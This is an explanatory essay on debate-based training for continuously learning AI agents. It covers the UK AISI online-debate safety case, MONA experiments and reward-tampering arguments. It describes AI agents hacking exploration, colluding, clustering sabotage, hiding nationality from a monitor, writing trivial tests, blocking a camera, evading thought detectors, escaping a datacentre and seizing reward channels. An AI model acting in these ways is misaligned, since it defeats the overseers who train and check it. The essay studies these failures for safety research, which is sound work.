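None of the experiments on models tested an agent that keeps learning from debate verdicts for months. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues changed any model weights. Kenton and colleagues trained a model, but on separate mathematics problems and in a run that ended when they chose. The model did not face the consequences of one answer while working on the next, and it began as a language model already trained on human text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton rely on this starting point when they assume that the debaters are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

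The judge's weaknesses could matter more over time. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, they found that the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. An agent that faced the same judge every day would have many chances to discover those mistakes. Debate kept the judge reliable for much longer than ordinary training did, but nobody has checked whether it would over months of varied work.

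Small changes in belief could also build up. In the tournaments, a gap of about 5 points after a debate means that each side had moved by roughly 2.5. Suppose an agent argues for the same position once a day, moves by 2.5 points each time, and keeps 80 per cent of its accumulated shift overnight. The shift after each day's debate would then approach

2.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 12.5 points

Nobody knows whether people's beliefs add up in this way, or whether an artificial agent's would, and arguing for different sides on different days might cancel much of the effect. Accuracy on mathematics problems would not reveal the effect, because Alice was always writing for a judge. Researchers could look for it by training an agent on verdicts for several months and regularly asking it questions whose answers the researchers already know, outside any debate and with no reward for persuading anyone.

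## The UK AI Security Institute's plan for debate training that never stops

Kenton and colleagues stopped the debates when they ended their training run. A system in use will meet questions its training didn't cover, and may behave differently on them. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues proposed continuing debate training for as long as anyone uses the system. Theirs is the most detailed proposal so far for feeding debate verdicts to a system throughout its use, although they had a language model in mind, not a brain-like agent.

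The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, presents its plan as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. This safety case is only a sketch, because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The Institute writes such sketches partly to find out what research is missing.

### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

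The system in the sketch helps an AI company with its own research. The danger is that it might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. A typical task, which would take a person 5 to 15 days, is to decide how a program that operates a computer should store information for reuse. The company doesn't ask the system questions that involve value judgements.

The company runs two copies. The oracle discusses research plans with staff but can't run any code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The agent does the research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours using the whole datacentre, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the agent and the datacentre, so that the agent can't use one run to prepare for the next.

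Both copies begin as a pretrained language model and learn through debate before anyone uses them. A model that simulates human judges decides the winner. During use, the debates continue on every answer the oracle gives and every action the agent takes. For an action, the copies might debate whether it is the right next step towards answering the research question. After every k steps, the company retrains the system on the verdicts, using the same reward as before. This is called online training because it happens during use, on the tasks the system is doing at the time.

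The company checks the finished paper more strictly. It trains another version of the model to debate whether the paper contains false claims, and uses the paper only if it passes all n debates. Suppose a false paper has a 20 per cent chance of passing one debate and a sound paper has a 95 per cent chance. If the debates were independent, the false paper would pass all five of five debates 0.03 per cent of the time, and the sound one 77 per cent. But if the false paper exploits a weakness that the judge has in every debate, five debates will catch it little more often than one would.

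### Four claims a developer would have to defend

The argument that this arrangement is safe has four parts:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain much by changing how it plays.
2. Debaters in that state give wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
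4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't check, so Buhl and colleagues assess the second claim by comparing debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same results as this procedure, and that the procedure is nearly always right. Prover-estimator debate is meant to establish that the results match. Whether the procedure is right depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over many debates, but shared biases would not. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure.

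For the last claim, they assume that every remaining error is deliberate and does as much harm as possible. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad. A run then contains one bad action on average. If sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions, the chance that a run contains enough is about one in nine million.

A scheming agent's errors would not be independent, though. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take all ten bad actions in the tenth, and its average would still be one per run. Retraining wouldn't prevent this, because debate fails to catch these errors. A developer would need to show that errors can't cluster, or that even a cluster would be harmless.

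### What a delay in retraining can cost

The third and fourth claims rely on the idea of a low-stakes setting, which comes from Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021). In such a setting, a small number of bad decisions can do only a little damage before retraining corrects them. The system may do badly at first in an unfamiliar kind of situation, but it then learns from the new cases, so developers don't have to foresee every difficult situation.

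Christiano expresses the goal as a limit on the total loss, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved:

loss = O(ρk√T)

Here ρ is the largest loss that any single decision could cause, including its later effects, if the system behaved well from then on. The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before it learns from an earlier one, and T is the total number of decisions. The O means the true limit may be some fixed multiple of this quantity.

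The limit comes from adding up the value lost through each decision. The loss from a bad decision is how much less value results if an aligned system takes over just after it instead of just before. The total over all T decisions can't exceed ρT. Training reduces this total further because the system being trained makes fewer mistakes as it learns, so it grows with the square root of T.

Suppose a decision can cost at most £10, and the fixed multiple is 1:

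| Delay k | Limit after 10,000 decisions | Limit after 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| 10 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| 100 | £100,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Worst possible loss, ρT | £100,000 | £10,000,000 |

Retraining ten times as often makes the limit ten times smaller. With a delay of 100, the limit after 10,000 decisions is no lower than the worst possible loss, so it is no reassurance. If one decision could cost £1 million, the limit after 10,000 decisions would be £100 million even with a delay of 1. Faster retraining can't make a setting low-stakes if a single mistake could ruin the company.

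The limit is provable only if the system's training objective is perfect and its loss function is convex, which roughly means it has a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks have much more complicated loss functions. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them but can't prove it.

Debate is not a perfect objective, so in a footnote Buhl and colleagues give a longer version:

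loss = O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The extra term covers the mistakes that remain even when the debaters play well. If ε′ is 1 per cent, this term is £1,000 after 10,000 decisions and £100,000 after a million. With a delay of 10, the two terms are equal at a million decisions, and after that the remaining mistakes cost more than the delay. So for an agent that works for many years, the quality of the verdicts would matter more than the speed of retraining.

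Christiano thinks that low-stakes settings can still be harmful. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could get worse through thousands of small changes that no one recognises as mistakes.

### Arguments a debater chooses not to try

A debater learns only from the arguments it tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them.

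Suppose Bob knows that Alice has faked a measurement. He can expose her and earn 1, or quibble about her wording and earn 0.5 on average. If he exposes her with probability p, a standard training method strengthens that choice in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (1 − 0.5)

When p is 0.1, this is 0.045. When p is 0.0001, it is 0.00005, or 900 times smaller, and when p is zero Bob never learns to expose her. His reward meanwhile levels off, so a developer could easily conclude that the debaters had reached equilibrium and training was finished.

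The two forks that kept quiet to protect a hidden bank account would be colluding in the same way. Buhl, who comments on the Alignment Forum as Marie_DB, says she is definitely worried about such collusion. She thinks evidence of how much more reward a debater could earn might reveal it, because a colluding debater gives up reward.

The safety case therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward. They consider this easier than proving that a model has no hidden motives, because developers can define and measure reward. One of their ideas is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward the best ones earn. Another is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably already playing her best. But this test only works if Bob also tries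 his best, which is doubtful if he is a fork of Alice.

Nobody yet knows how to obtain such a guarantee. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and strongly expect that closing it will require new methods for looking inside models. A commenter on the version that UK AISI posted on the forum doubts that the problem is any easier than alignment itself. Suppose a model knows a password that people could check but not guess. If the password is eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so random exploration would almost never find it. A guarantee that covers this case would amount to a way of getting a model to reveal anything it knows that people can verify.

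The same commenter expects debaters to keep improving with further training, which would make it hard to say when they had improved enough. More limited guarantees might still be useful, and the commenter thinks developers can handle some cases of exploration hacking at some levels of ability.

### Putting a lifelong learner in the datacentre

The claim about online training would be easier to defend if a lifelong learner replaced the language model. Such an agent already learns from everything it does, so developers wouldn't have to add a retraining process. They would also worry less about a system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, because its training would never end.

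The delay k could be very short, but it depends on the judge's speed as well as the learner's. If the agent acts every second and a debate takes a minute, k is about 60 no matter how quickly the agent learns. A simulated judge would have to decide nearly all the debates, and it too would need retraining as the agent's work changed.

Learning during use also makes the agent more capable. Buhl and colleagues note that online training could give even their language model access to more harmful actions, letting it sabotage a paper in fewer steps. In the earlier example, the agent took an average of one bad action per run and needed ten to succeed. If it needed only two, the chance that a run contained enough of them would rise from one in nine million to about one in four, even if its errors were independent. A lifelong learner should improve much more than a language model that is updated occasionally,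 so developers would have to keep revising their estimate of what it could do.

The reset is harder to keep for a lifelong learner. The company resets the datacentre so that the agent can't leave itself files, hidden code or half-finished plans. With a language model, the company could delete all of these and still keep the updates from the debates. But a lifelong learner stores its corrections and its plans in the same weights. Restoring an old copy after each run would erase what the agent had learned from the verdicts, while keeping the new weights would let it carry a plan from one run to the next.

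Developers could accept this loss and restore the same copy every 12 hours, which would give them a skilled agent that never remembers more than half a day of its current job. That might be enough for short research questions, but it would rule out six-month projects, where people would most want an agent that keeps learning. Buhl and colleagues point out that even the reset language model might coordinate across runs, because every run uses the same underlying system and could predict what the others will do.

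Buhl and colleagues assume that debate training begins with a pretrained language model, but a brain-like agent would probably have its own goals by the time it could debate anything difficult. It might also know enough about its training to see which arguments it would be better off not trying. The risk of exploration hacking could therefore be high from the first debate.

It would be hard to tell when such an agent had reached equilibrium. For a language model, developers could look for the point at which more training hardly increases the reward. But a lifelong learner that discovers a new statistical method can use it in its next debate, where it may create new ways to win. Its play might settle down for a month and then change completely. The first claim would have to become a claim about how closely the agent follows an equilibrium that keeps changing, and the sketch has no argument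 for that.

Finally, the sketch assumes that the questions stay similar. A commenter in the forum discussion worried that debates would give judges questions so unfamiliar that the judges' answers would become unreliable. Buhl (posting as Marie_DB) replied that the plan is to keep the questions during use close to those in training, and perhaps to continue training the simulated judges. Keeping the questions similar is feasible for a company that chooses its own research questions, but much harder with an agent that invents concepts as it works, because the debates will be about those concepts even if the original question was familiar.

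Irving, who took part in the same UK AISI discussion, hopes to find protocols that report uncertainty when questions are too different from those people usually get right. He accepts that the method won't be competitive if the questions people most need answered are too unfamiliar. For an agent that keeps learning, debate could stop giving usable verdicts at about the time the agent begins to know more than anyone else.

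### Byrnes's two exceptions

Byrnes also thinks that constant learning solves part of the problem. *Foom & Doom 2* distinguishes a bad reward function from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward function is good but the value function learns the wrong thing from it. The value function may be badly wrong about plans unlike anything the agent has tried, but as soon as the agent carries out such a plan, the resulting reward corrects the estimate.

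Suppose a research agent values overstating its results at 5, although the true reward is −2. As in the sweater example, it corrects its estimate by half of each error. The first time it overstates a result, the error is −7 and the value falls to 1.5. The second time, the value falls to −0.25, and the agent loses interest in overstating. Byrnes argues that this kind of mistake matters in only two situations for a continuous learner, whereas researchers who think of training and deployment as separate stages worry about it in general.

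One problem is that later training cannot undo some actions. If the agent sends a copy of itself out of the datacentre, a large negative reward may teach the original never to do it again, but the copy remains outside. An agent that edits its own reward function may even prevent training from correcting it.

The other is what Byrnes calls deliberate incomplete exploration. People avoid addictive drugs because they know taking them would change what they want. Similarly, an agent might estimate the value of admitting a failed experiment at −5, although the judge would reward it with 3. If the agent foresees that a few such rewards would make it more honest, and doesn't want that, it can avoid ever admitting a failure, so its estimate stays at −5.

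These exceptions match two assumptions in Buhl and colleagues' argument. The low-stakes claim rules out irreversible actions, at least those that do serious harm in a few steps. The exploration guarantee rules out deliberately avoided experiences, and Byrnes writes in a footnote that exploration hacking is either the same thing or a special case of it. The exceptions and assumptions match because both arguments rely on reward to correct behaviour, and reward can correct only what an agent has already done. This suggests that both problems would remain if brain-like agents replaced language models.

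But the two accounts differ on whether avoidance is always bad. A person who refuses a drug is protecting good values, and an agent might likewise refuse to practise deceptive arguments because it doesn't want to become deceptive. If deception would fool the judge, this restraint would count as a failure to seek reward under an exploration guarantee. Buhl and colleagues recognise that more exploration may not help when the reward is wrong, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how accurate the judge's verdicts are. Byrnes has a separate objection to rewards that depend only on an agent's outward behaviour.

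Some theoretical work tries to deal with irreversible actions by letting an agent ask for help before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that trial and error isn't enough, because an untried action might lead to "paradise or disaster" and the agent can't predict which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies a similar arrangement, in which a mentor, such as a doctor who can take over from an AI surgeon, guides the agent away from harmful actions before it tries them. This would help a lifelong learner that wanted to avoid disasters and could tell when it was on unfamiliar ground, but an agent that wanted to escape would have no reason to ask.

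For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that the system propose many possible actions, which debate would assess before the system carried one out. A brain-like agent could submit its plans to debate because it already considers several before acting. But it would also decide which plans to submit, so developers would still need to know whether it was holding any back.

### Doubts and later work

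Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They had only limited evidence on whether debate works in practice, and they left open what should count as one action inside the datacentre. Kenton and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence in a 2026 experiment, which showed that training on verdicts can keep a model accurate for longer, but they did not test training during use.

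A commenter in the UK AISI discussion expected the arrangement to fail because the debaters, perhaps together with the simulated judge, would persuade someone to let them out. The commenter was thinking of AI other than language models, and doubted that much time would pass between an AI good enough to help and one far beyond human ability. Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim is "the weakest part" of the sketch. She said the sketch should have given more weight to the possibility that the company won't follow the procedure, or that the agent will interfere with its own training inside the datacentre. She was more optimistic than the commenter that other safeguards could prevent this for a while, during which debate would help catch subtler sabotage.

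A lifelong learner would put more strain on those safeguards. It would have longer to learn how its training worked, and Byrnes expects such agents to become superhuman quickly, whereas the sketch explicitly assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman.

Three of the sketch's four authors returned to the subject in May 2026. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them intended sabotage. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise, so mistakes can go unnoticed. Their summary, posted under the same title, adds that research done by AI is under more pressure than human research to win people's approval, which makes its errors harder to find.

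The summary also warns that correct pieces of evidence can be combined badly, for instance if developers treat several tests as independent when they share a blind spot. An honest lifelong learner would not protect against this, because it could sincerely believe the mistaken assessment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that industries with long experience of safety cases use them throughout a system's life, whereas AI alignment researchers tend to use them to justify a system that developers have already built. Online training partly answers this criticism, because it continues for as long as the system is in use. But the safety case for a lifelong learner would go out of date as the agent changed, so the developer would have to keep checking all four claims.

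In June 2026, Irving and Pfau helped launch a new research organisation. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues write in its announcement, *Sequent*, that "Alignment is not on track" and that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. They plan to automate much of their own research and to use theory to decide which results to trust, because a proof is easier to rely on than a large number of experiments. This research could strengthen the claim that debate rewards honesty, and perhaps lead to an exploration guarantee. The low-stakes claim also depends on the datacentre's security and the conduct of the people who run it, which a company would have to establish by inspection.

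## A lidar design project: debate verdicts as reward for an agent that plans

Online training would give an agent a steady supply of verdicts, but what it learns from them depends on which of its thoughts get credit. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* contains a good test case, in which Byrnes imagines an agent whose job is to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances.

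The agent thinks in isolation, perhaps for several hours. It can read a stored copy of the internet but can't send anything out. It then proposes one action, such as emailing a supplier. Normally a person or a simple program carries out the action, and the agent goes back to thinking. Every so often, the developers pause the project before anyone acts on the proposal and judge how sensible it looks. These judgements are the agent's only reward.

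Byrnes developed this version in a long discussion with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Ought's version relied on keeping each piece of hidden reasoning small, whereas this one lets the agent think for five hours in ways nobody can read. Its narrower aim is to avoid rewarding small, unnoticed grabs for power. Suppose the lidar agent talks a supplier into giving it access to the supplier's accounts, and the project speeds up. If reward depended on progress, training would reinforce the trick, and the agent might try something bolder next time.

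### Where the credit stops

A debate could supply the judgement. Alice, the agent, defends her proposal, and Bob, a fork that has worked on the same project, attacks it. The judge's verdict becomes a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose Alice has three thoughts before she makes a proposal: the laser is the most expensive part, a weaker laser might be good enough, and a supplier could quote a price for one. Her proposal gets a verdict of 0.8. As in the sweater example, the reward first raises the value of the last thought. Over many similar episodes the value spreads back to the earlier thoughts, and Alice learns which lines of thinking lead to winning proposals.

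The credit has to stop at the end of the previous step. The ordinary temporal-difference update adds the term γV(s′), where s′ is now the start of Alice's next period of thinking. V(s′) includes the verdicts she expects later, so a proposal gains value if it makes future debates easier to win. The stepwise scheme removes that term:

δ = r − V(s)

Suppose Alice can either ask two suppliers for quotes or move the project's test records to a server she controls. The judge slightly prefers the quotes. But once Alice controls the records, she can alter the evidence in the next debate. With γ at 0.9, the two proposals settle at these values:

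| Proposal | Verdict now | Average verdict on the next proposal | Value with the ordinary update | Value with the update cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for quotes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| Take over the records | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.31 | 0.5 |

With the ordinary update, Alice learns to take over the records, even though the judge liked that proposal less. With the update cut off, she learns to ask for quotes, even if nobody realises that the server was a trick.

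The value function learns to estimate the next verdict. Cheap lidar matters to Alice only because the judge cares about it. Byrnes compares her to an employee who believes, every time he writes an email, that the world will end just before he presses Send, and that his boss will then send him to heaven or hell depending on how good the email looks. Even lazy or selfish employees don't think like this, because they know they will have to deal with the reply.

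Using a debate as the score can also reward the wrong thoughts. Alice may win with a poor proposal because she defended it well, and the update would then reward the thoughts that led to the proposal. Developers could have a second fork defend the proposal and pass only the verdict back to the original. This would also keep the original from talking itself into believing its own case, as the tournament debaters did. However, a skilful defence could still inflate the score.

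The cut may also fail in a brain-like agent. Byrnes holds that an idea can gain value in a single step if it is present throughout a plan. Suppose Alice has taken over the records for an innocent reason, and then wins a debate while thinking "I control the records". That idea gains value, so when she next considers a plan that would give her control of some records, the plan contains an idea she already likes. No credit has crossed the boundary, but she has still learned to want something that helps her later. This is an inference from Byrnes's account of the brain, and nobody has tested it.

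### The MONA experiments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, gave the idea a mathematical form and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent looks only one step ahead and relies on r_A to account for later effects.

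Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent has an incentive to control anything that its action can affect and that can affect the reward it is maximising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this includes every later situation and every later reward. MONA limits it to the current step, which still includes the overseer's approval, so the agent has a reason to mislead the overseer about the present proposal.

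Their experiments used the same rewards for both kinds of training and changed only how many earlier steps each reward was credited to. In one, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on hidden tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected how it explored.

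In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had arranged the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality 100 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

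0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent scored higher than this while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by dwelling on missing information when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

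The last experiment was a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with the other box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the published data. He also tried replacing the perfect overseer with one that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour from examples:

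| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did what was intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is the closest to what a real project would have, since no real overseer is perfect. But Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agent mostly failed to do anything useful, so its behavior isn't good evidence that learned approval is safe.

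### Whether a debate can give the approval

Approval protects against tricks only if it doesn't depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by giving it to a separate, frozen model and checking whether that model made the right decision. The hidden use of nationality came back, because the agent learned to steer the frozen model with its tone.

A debate about a proposal can avoid this if it ends before anyone acts on the proposal. The paper mentions tournaments and prediction markets as possible sources of approval, since an overseer can consult people or systems that know more. But these sources may predict a good score without explaining where it comes from. A trader in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and bet that the decision will be right. Bob has a better incentive, because he can win the debate by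 pointing out the trick.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The same paper warns that such cheating is more likely when the agent can explain its action before the overseer scores it, and a debate is largely a long explanation. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge. Each debate can also still fail in the ways any debate can, such as through an obfuscated argument or a biased judge.

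### Why Byrnes expects the agent to achieve little

Byrnes accepts that the scheme solves the problem it addresses. Alice would learn to make her proposals look better than they are, and might mislead the judge about things the judge can't check. But he agrees with Karnofsky that this is much less dangerous than learning to grab power in the world.

His stronger complaint is that the agent would be less capable, a loss he calls "potentially infinite". Part of the loss arises because, as in the start-up example, an overseer who hasn't lived through the project lacks the context to tell which proposals would advance it.

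Gathering information would be especially hard to reward. Suppose Alice says she is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for a certain kind of laser pulse, and proposes spending $225 on the official safety standard. She may already know the answer from something else she has read. The judge can tell whether he would be unsure himself, but not whether Alice is. Training can therefore reward purchases that only appear to resolve her confusion. Byrnes regards this as a serious handicap because people depend heavily on noticing what confuses them and finding out more.

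Alice would also give up good ideas that nobody else can understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would rarely if ever find such a move. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly notice and correct.

They are less pessimistic about ordinary competence. If the approval for each action equals how well an expert would do after that action, the trained agent performs at least as well as the expert, and it can do better because it picks the best next action at each step. The proof requires accurate approval for every action the agent might consider, which Byrnes thinks an outsider can't provide for a long project.

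A fork would supply the context, and Bob also knows whether he was unsure about the laser limit before the debate. But he still has to convince the judge, so the loss in capability would depend on how much of that knowledge he can prove. Byrnes worries that his complaints have good answers he didn't try hard enough to find.

### Wants that outlast the next verdict

Suppose the cut-off works perfectly and the agent remains capable. Byrnes still expects it to develop wishes about the distant future.

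To predict a verdict, Alice has to predict what the judge expects to happen, and the judge's expectations are somewhat correlated with what will happen. So the plans that would lead to cheap lidar are usually also the plans the judge will like. A value function that assigns high value to getting cheap lidar could fit the history of verdicts about as well as one that assigns high value to pleasing the judge. Byrnes thinks these systems tend to keep whichever one they find first. Training would correct Alice if she gave up immediate reward for later goals, but it strengthens her long-term desires as long as they help her win the next debate.

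Giving Alice hours to think in private rewards her for planning, inventing strategies, knowing her own weaknesses and understanding how the judge decides. If she also has goals for the future, those same skills would help her make a proposal that is the first step in an escape. A bad verdict afterwards would come too late, which is the situation the low-stakes assumption is meant to exclude.

Karnofsky is more hopeful. In remarks that Byrnes quotes, he agrees that such a problem could arise but thinks it "noticeably less likely" than the problem of rewarding an agent for pursuing unintended outcomes. He thinks there is a significant chance that nobody learns to shape an AI's motives from the inside and that wrongly generalised goals still don't cause a disaster.

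Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree largely because they have different kinds of system in mind. Byrnes says he would mostly share Karnofsky's optimism about an AI whose training was 99.999 per cent imitation of human text and the rest reinforcement learning. Such a system would mainly make plans that people make, and few people plan coups against humanity. But he doubts that such training could produce a transformative AI, and a brain-like agent would not learn by this kind of imitation at all. Karnofsky's hope therefore seems reasonable for language models trained with only a little reinforcement learning, but it has much less support for the agent in the lidar example.

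### Learning not to get caught

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes makes a broader objection that also applies to debate verdicts. He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on what an agent visibly does or the state of the world. Game scores and people's ratings of a chatbot's answers are both behaviorist. A reward for curiosity is not, because it depends on what the agent already knows.

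No behaviorist reward can punish an act that leaves no visible sign. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for lies that someone catches, so training fits "don't lie" slightly less well than "don't lie if anyone could find out". Suppose Alice gains 1 by hiding a failed test and loses 9 if Bob proves it. If he proves it half the time, hiding a failure brings her

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4

on average, and she learns that it is a bad idea. But she has a detailed world model. If she can identify cases with only a 5 per cent risk, such as a test that no instrument recorded, hiding the failure brings 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5. Byrnes notes that a game-playing program can already learn to avoid Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue, so he expects a far more capable agent to learn this kind of exception easily.

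Developers might plant fake opportunities to misbehave and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes replies with the example of a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him from wanting to be free.

Christiano has suggested that the reward should come from a system that gets smarter along with the agent, and Bob would fit this description well. Rohin Shah, one of the MONA researchers, argued in the comments that such helpers only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. In the example, Alice gains from hiding a failure only when she is more than 90 per cent sure of succeeding, and such cases may be rare if Bob knows everything she knows.

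Shah also argued that training rewards an agent over a limited period, so secretly gathering power should appeal to it only if doing so increases its reward within that period. Byrnes disagrees because people routinely plan further ahead than any period over which they have been rewarded. His ten-year-old, for example, has a 30-year career plan. He also compares the agent to a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and decides he would like to go to space. Adults can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but they would find it much harder to stop him wanting to go.

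Shah and Byrnes are partly answering different questions. Shah's point is about whether an agent will have worthwhile chances to cheat, and Byrnes's is about whether it would take one. A well-informed opponent greatly reduces those chances but only slightly reduces the agent's willingness to take them. With Bob in place, Alice learns "don't do what Bob can prove" instead of "don't get caught". That lesson doesn't cover bad acts that Bob knows about but can't prove to the judge. Because Bob earns reward by winning, he may also accuse Alice falsely, which would teach her to look innocent whether or not she is.

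### Debating the agent's thoughts

Byrnes would rather use rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking, as he believes human rewards do. To build this into an artificial agent, designers would need a way to read some of its thoughts, even crudely, and feed them into its reward function.

A debate could help interpret the readings. Suppose a detector shows that Alice was thinking about the judge's reaction when she decided to leave a failed test out of her proposal. Bob could argue that she meant to deceive the judge, and Alice could argue that she only wanted to keep the proposal short. Because Bob is a fork of Alice, he has nearly the same internal representations and could say what such a pattern usually means. If the judge's verdict then counted towards her reward, she could be penalized for what she intended as well as for what she did. No one seems to have trained an agent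 this way.

Thoughts can also adapt to a detector. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that an imperfect reward for thoughts still rewards breaking the rules when the agent can fake the internal sign of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, and added that some rewards for thoughts, including curiosity, don't help with honesty at all. A visible version of this problem occurred in the loan experiment, where a model kept using nationality while its text passed the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to spread.

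Michael Cohen, whose work on imitation Wyeth relied on, gives an example in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022). Suppose developers never give an agent a reward above 0.9. If its world model predicts a reward of 1 for some plan, the agent must be expecting to interfere with the reward. The developers can shut it down when they see this prediction. But if they instead train it to avoid plans with this prediction, it will look for plans that interfere just enough to keep the predicted reward at 0.9.

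This suggests keeping at least one detector out of training and using it only to stop the agent. Byrnes's proposal doesn't allow this for every detector, because some reading of the agent's thoughts has to affect its reward. To learn more with little effort, another commenter suggested building small artificial worlds, penalising the internal activity that initially accompanies misbehaviour, and measuring how quickly agents learn to misbehave without that activity. Adding an opponent who can see the same activity would test whether debate slows this learning.

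### Taking over the reward channel

So far Alice has tried to win debates by misleading the judge. She could also try to control the place where the verdict is recorded.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced planner is likely to tamper with its reward. Suppose Alice receives a reward of 1 whenever she wins. The reward might come from making good proposals, or from the number 1 appearing in a certain computer's memory. Every ordinary verdict fits both explanations, but she could test them by secretly changing the number to 1 once after losing. If a reward followed, the second explanation would be correct, and her best plan would be to take permanent control of the computer.

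Cohen's essay defends six assumptions behind the argument. In plain words, they are:

1. The agent can think of explanations for its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts on them rationally.
3. It isn't strongly biased against the explanation that involves the computer's memory.
4. Testing the two explanations is cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, some sequence of actions probably achieves it.
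6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

An agent for which all six assumptions hold would want to protect its reward against every possible threat. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result as people competing with the agent for resources such as energy, and losing. Cohen puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 39 per cent or more if people build AGI by 2070, but this figure combines his own guesses about laws, companies and technology.

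Some critics reply that training with reward doesn't make an agent care about reward, since people don't spend their lives trying to maximise dopamine. Cohen answers that people also have inborn drives, so they are a poor guide to a system that learns everything from reward. He adds that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what produces reward in each one and pursue it. This example shows that a very capable agent must be able to aim for reward, but it is weaker evidence that the agent will do so whenever it can. Byrnes allows that an agent might sincerely want to write a good scientific paper, but he expects it to want to impress the graders instead. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking.

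Other researchers have tried to design agents without this incentive. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, studies when an agent gains from interfering with its reward. A post by three of them, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, proposes that an agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that rewriting the function would not benefit it. Cohen objects that the agent could still control the function's input. For example, Alice could feed the scoring program a false transcript without changing the program.

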